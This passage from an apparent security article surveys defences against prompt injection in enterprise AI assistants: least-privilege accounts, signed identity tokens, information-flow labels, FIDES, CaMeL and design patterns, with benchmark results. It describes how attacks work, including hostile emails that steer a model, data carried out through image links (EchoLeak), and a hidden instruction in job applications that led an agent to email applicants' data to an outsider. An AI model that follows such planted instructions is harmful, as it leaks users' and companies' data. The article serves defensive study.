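If this endpoint had the same flaw as Lilli's, an attacker could put SQL in a field name. A nested query to copy a message would fail because the account can't read conversations, and a command to change a prompt would fail because the account can't update prompts. The database enforces these permissions itself, however the attacker words the command.

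The attacker could still add false search records or fill the disk. Developers may want the database to return each new record's number, which requires read permission. They should grant it only for the column that holds the number, because read access to the whole table would expose every employee's searches.

Separate accounts in one database are enough to contain this injection. Separate databases also help if someone steals an administrator's password for one of them. Each service should run in its own process and hold only its own password, because an attacker who can run code inside a process, as in the Chroma flaw, can use every password it holds. This design adds accounts to maintain and slows investigations, since no single query can combine all the records.

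An agent's tools need the same limits. *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark, tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with hostile instructions hidden in the data. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 52% of AgentDojo's banking and messaging cases. When the researchers isolated the agent using seL4, a small operating system kernel, but still let it call every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases, so isolation alone did little.

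### Passing the user's identity through every call

Narrow accounts do not distinguish between employees. The chat service has to be able to read everyone's conversations, so a missing check in its code could show one officer another's history. To prevent this, the systems behind the assistant need to know who is asking:

1. The officer signs in, and the company's identity system issues a signed token that expires after a short time.
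2. The assistant exchanges it for a token that works only with the claims system and identifies both the officer and the assistant.
3. The claims system verifies the signature and applies the officer's permissions, along with any tighter limits on the assistant.
4. The claims system records both identities in its log.

If the assistant passed the officer's name as plain text, an attacker who controlled the assistant could substitute any other name. With signed tokens, the attacker can act only as employees whose tokens pass through the assistant during the attack.

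*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) argues for permission checks at retrieval, memory, tools and agent actions, as well as in the user interface. In one example, a support agent calls a tool with broader permissions than the employee it is helping. AGL-1 is a reference model, not an experiment, so it does not show how much these checks reduce losses.

Some work has no user behind it. A connector that copies files overnight still needs its own narrow account.

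Identity checks would have protected the search histories in Lilli but would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was allowed to read everything involved. David C describes a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that reduces a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A model reading a claimant's email would then have only the claimant's access, so it could not help the officer compare the email with internal notes. Information-flow control is more flexible because it restricts what the model can do with the text after reading it.

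### Labels for secrecy and trust

In information-flow control, every piece of text carries a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this older security method to AI agents. Text derived from two sources, x and y, inherits the strictest labels:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

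trust(result) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear in both lists.

Suppose the officer's conversation contains a secret memo on settlement limits and an email from a claimant. The memo is trusted, and only the officer and her manager may read it. The email is untrusted, and its readers are the officer and the claimant. Anything the model writes from both is untrusted and has one permitted reader:

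{officer, manager} ∩ {officer, claimant} = {officer}

Before each outgoing action, a program outside the model checks the labels. One common rule allows the action if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if everything that led to the action is trusted. In this conversation, it gives these results:

| Proposed action | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Show the officer a plain-text summary | Officer | Allow |
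| Load a picture from the claimant's server, with memo text in the address | Claimant | Block |
| Email the claimant a reply | Claimant | Block, or ask the officer |
| Send the summary to the manager | Manager | Block, or ask the officer |

The email may cause the model to request the picture, but the program blocks the request. The program also blocks the harmless request in the last row, to send the summary to the manager, because the manager did not receive the claimant's email and so is not permitted to read text based on it. If the conversation contained only the memo, everything in it would be trusted and the officer could have the assistant send the memo to anyone.

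Actions that change something, such as approving a payment, need a separate rule that only trusted text may trigger them. A secrecy rule alone would let a hostile email trigger a payment as long as no secret left the company.

Labels can also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that handles Alex's unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about them. Under the labels, only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the assistant cannot send it to Marco without asking.

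The check also has to cover the assistant's answers. Costa and colleagues check only tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless. That would have missed EchoLeak, in which data leaked through an image in the answer. Microsoft suggests treating the display of a link to an unapproved site as sending data to the public.

Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. In the version of this system that Microsoft released for developers in May, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads email, the system loses its protection against hostile emails. A company should make unlabelled text untrusted and secret by default.

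A company's own documents are harder to label. Microsoft and GitHub mark content from private code repositories as trusted. If the insurer did the same with its wiki, it would also trust any instruction an employee planted there. If it marked every page that staff can edit as untrusted, nearly every conversation would become untrusted and the assistant would constantly ask for approval. A reasonable compromise is to trust only the approved documents in the authoritative collection.

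### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

Once a model reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards becomes untrusted. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by keeping the email away from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to book a call if the claimant requested one:

1. The planner calls the mail tool. FIDES stores the email and gives the planner only a reference to it, such as `email_1`.
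2. The planner has a second model read `email_1` and answer whether it requests a call. The second model has no tools, and the software limits its answer to yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner has the second model extract the proposed time. FIDES stores this as `time_1`.
4. The planner passes `time_1` to the calendar tool without reading it.

A hostile email could produce a false yes or a strange time, but it cannot give the planner a new instruction. The company has to decide whether a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text should be allowed to trigger a booking.

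Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages show how many tasks each design completed when there was no attack:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

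The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so the checks provided the guarantee. Labels and checks alone cut average task completion across the four sets of tasks from 84% to 42%. FIDES, which also hides text, reached 50%.

Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule forbids for untrusted files. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the references. With FIDES, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

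FIDES tracks text that moves from one place to another, but its developers acknowledge that an attacker may still learn something from which action the assistant takes. If the assistant contacts a repair firm only when a secret limit exceeds $5,000, the firm learns something about the limit even if the message doesn't mention it.

### CaMeL: writing the plan first

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, fixes the plan before any model reads outside text. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which might look like this:

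```
notes = read_notes(4471)
email = latest_email(4471)
summary = reader_model("Compare these", notes, email)
show(summary)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan, and nothing in the email can add a line to it. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks those records before every tool call. The summary could still contain a hostile picture link, so the interpreter needs a rule for `show` too.

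According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Several 2026 tests found a much higher cost:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks, or 37.5%, with its security rules switched on.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
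- *Kairos* (2026) found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. The undefended agent managed only 53%, so the loss may have been small.

All three papers present a competing system, so their authors have a reason to emphasise CaMeL's weaknesses. CaMeL's results also depend on how testers set it up, because its planner writes the program before seeing any tool's output and needs a description of that output in advance.

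Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, supplied those descriptions and tested five models on a set of professional tasks. CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In these tests, CaMeL enforced the fixed plan but no rules on who may receive data, so full protection would probably lower the completion rate further.

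Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks on each model in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5 may have resisted every attack because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, since tests in which attackers adapted found successful attacks on every leading model evaluated. The case for enforcing rules outside the model, as CaMeL does, therefore depends on the threat from attackers who keep trying new wording.

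A defense that stops every attack can also make the assistant much less useful. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that removes tools the model classifies as unnecessary stopped all 576 attacks, but the agent completed only 25% of tasks. The undefended agent completed 87%, and 4.3% of attacks on it succeeded. *The Same Zero* also reports 11 attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had missed.

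Defences may reduce an agent's usefulness more when its task changes along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested such tasks and found that a GPT-4o agent completed far fewer of them with any of the compared defences than with none.

Running extra models costs money too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured token use for agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used nearly 30 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

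### Counting the approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons treat labels unfairly. Many real agents ask a person before taking any consequential action, while a benchmark lets the undefended agent act without asking. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks OpenAI's o3-mini could complete without needing any approval:

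| Design | When it needs approval | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Before every consequential action | 24% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | When labels conflict | 36% |
| FIDES | When labels conflict | 50% |
| Prudentia | When labels conflict | 59% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can avoid conflicts. It can also ask the user to approve a whole document instead of each action. If a colleague emails the officer a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving each job separately.

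Labels make an agent more independent by this measure. The comparison is fair for an agent that sends emails or makes payments, but not for an assistant that only answers questions, which may never have needed approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user would reject every malicious action, but approving a whole email is risky if it contains hidden text.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so 93% is not an error rate. The finding still suggests that an assistant should ask for permission rarely and show exactly which data would go to whom.

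Flowsh extends labels to programs that an agent runs. It records which files a program reads, checks each network request before it leaves, and holds file changes until they pass the check. On 17 office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

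### Simpler designs for narrower assistants

A company that needs only a few functions can avoid much of this machinery. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build this in:

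| Pattern | How the insurer could use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show claim status", and never reads the result | Little through stored text, but the assistant cannot summarise anything |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading the email | Change the wording of a message that the plan already includes |
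| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no | Get their own file wrongly counted |
| Dual model | One model plans while another, without tools, reads the email | Corrupt the text that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the contents that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's question before the model writes the answer | Use hostile text in the retrieved documents |

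Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies. The patterns can be combined. For an assistant that only answers questions, the insurer could fix the sequence as search, summarise and display. Hostile text could then distort a summary but could not start another search or send a message. The display would have to exclude external images and links.

### Is there a parameterised query for language models?

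David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix like parameterised queries, because language models do not separate instructions from data. On this view, companies can reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Microsoft is more optimistic, saying in its post on information-flow control that a rule against untrusted data influencing consequential actions "closes off prompt injection". The model is as easy to mislead as before, but the rule prevents it from taking those actions when misled.

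Peters-Gill and colleagues' design for several agents closely resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a message with instructions and passes any outside text separately:

`notify(message="Send the summary to Julie", variables={"summary": summary})`

The receiving planner reads the message but not the summary. The interpreter rejects any message that contains text from a tool, much as a parameterised query keeps user input out of the SQL command.

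They added this separation because protecting each agent individually was not enough. In their demonstration, one CaMeL agent read job applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent pasted a summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as the user's words and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Lilli's developers made a similar mistake with field names.

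Unlike a database, which can store a sentence without interpreting it, an assistant must interpret an email to summarise it, and the email can mislead the model. Users also sometimes want a document to determine what the assistant does, as when the officer asks it to do what her manager's email says.

Labelled data flow gives actions much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, but it doesn't ensure that answers are true. This is compatible with most of David C's argument in the NCSC post, which cites the CaMeL paper and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

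### Matching controls to the attacks

The table pairs the main steps of the earlier incidents and demonstrations with controls that could have stopped them. "Argued for" means the case for a control rests on reasoning about the mechanism rather than on a test against that step.

| Attack step | Control | Cost | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli: an anonymous agent reaches an endpoint | Login on every endpoint; private network | Less convenient access for staff | Stolen logins | Established practice |
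| Lilli: injected SQL reaches conversations | Insert-only account | More accounts to maintain | False search records | Standard database feature |
| Lilli: injected SQL could rewrite prompts | Read-only prompts with signatures | Slower changes | A harmful prompt that someone approved | Argued for |
| Lilli: the agent opens other users' histories | Signed user identity, checked by the data store | Changes to every connected service | Access through a hijacked user session | Argued for |
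| Bain: a log exposes year-long login tokens | No tokens in logs; short expiry | More frequent logins | Tokens stolen from infected computers | Established practice |
| EchoLeak: an email steers the model | FIDES or CaMeL | Fewer completed tasks; more model calls | Misleading summaries | Benchmarks |
| EchoLeak: a picture request carries data out | Label check on displayed content | Some blocked pictures and links | Wrong labels; hints from the agent's choices | Argued for |
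| CoSnitch: a link submits a question | Untrusted label on the question until the user confirms it | An extra click | Users who confirm without reading | Argued for |
| ReLeak: Python code contacts an outside server | Label check on network requests, as in Flowsh | Fewer completed tasks | A flaw in the isolation itself | Small benchmark |
| ReLeak: a server follows a link in a saved file | Labels stored with the file and checked by every service | Changes to every service that opens files | Services that ignore the labels | Argued for |
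| Notion: a supplier keeps conversations | Less data sent to suppliers | Fewer features | Whatever the supplier still needs | Argued for |

There is little evidence from deployed systems about how well these controls work together. Anthropic's approval figure comes from real use, but it measures how people respond to prompts, not how many attacks they stop. The results for FIDES, CaMeL and Flowsh come from simulated tasks. Microsoft has released FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and its label support in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent does not yet cover every tool. Neither announcement includes data on how often the checks stopped an attack or interrupted legitimate work at a company using them.

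A company can test its own controls without waiting for such figures. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that assumes an attacker has already taken over the model. The researchers insert the malicious tool call directly and check whether the software around the model blocks it. The insurer could do the same by requesting an image whose web address contains a harmless marked memo, or by logging in as the search recorder and trying to read a conversation. If either attempt succeeds, the control it tested has failed, however well the model resists hostile emails.
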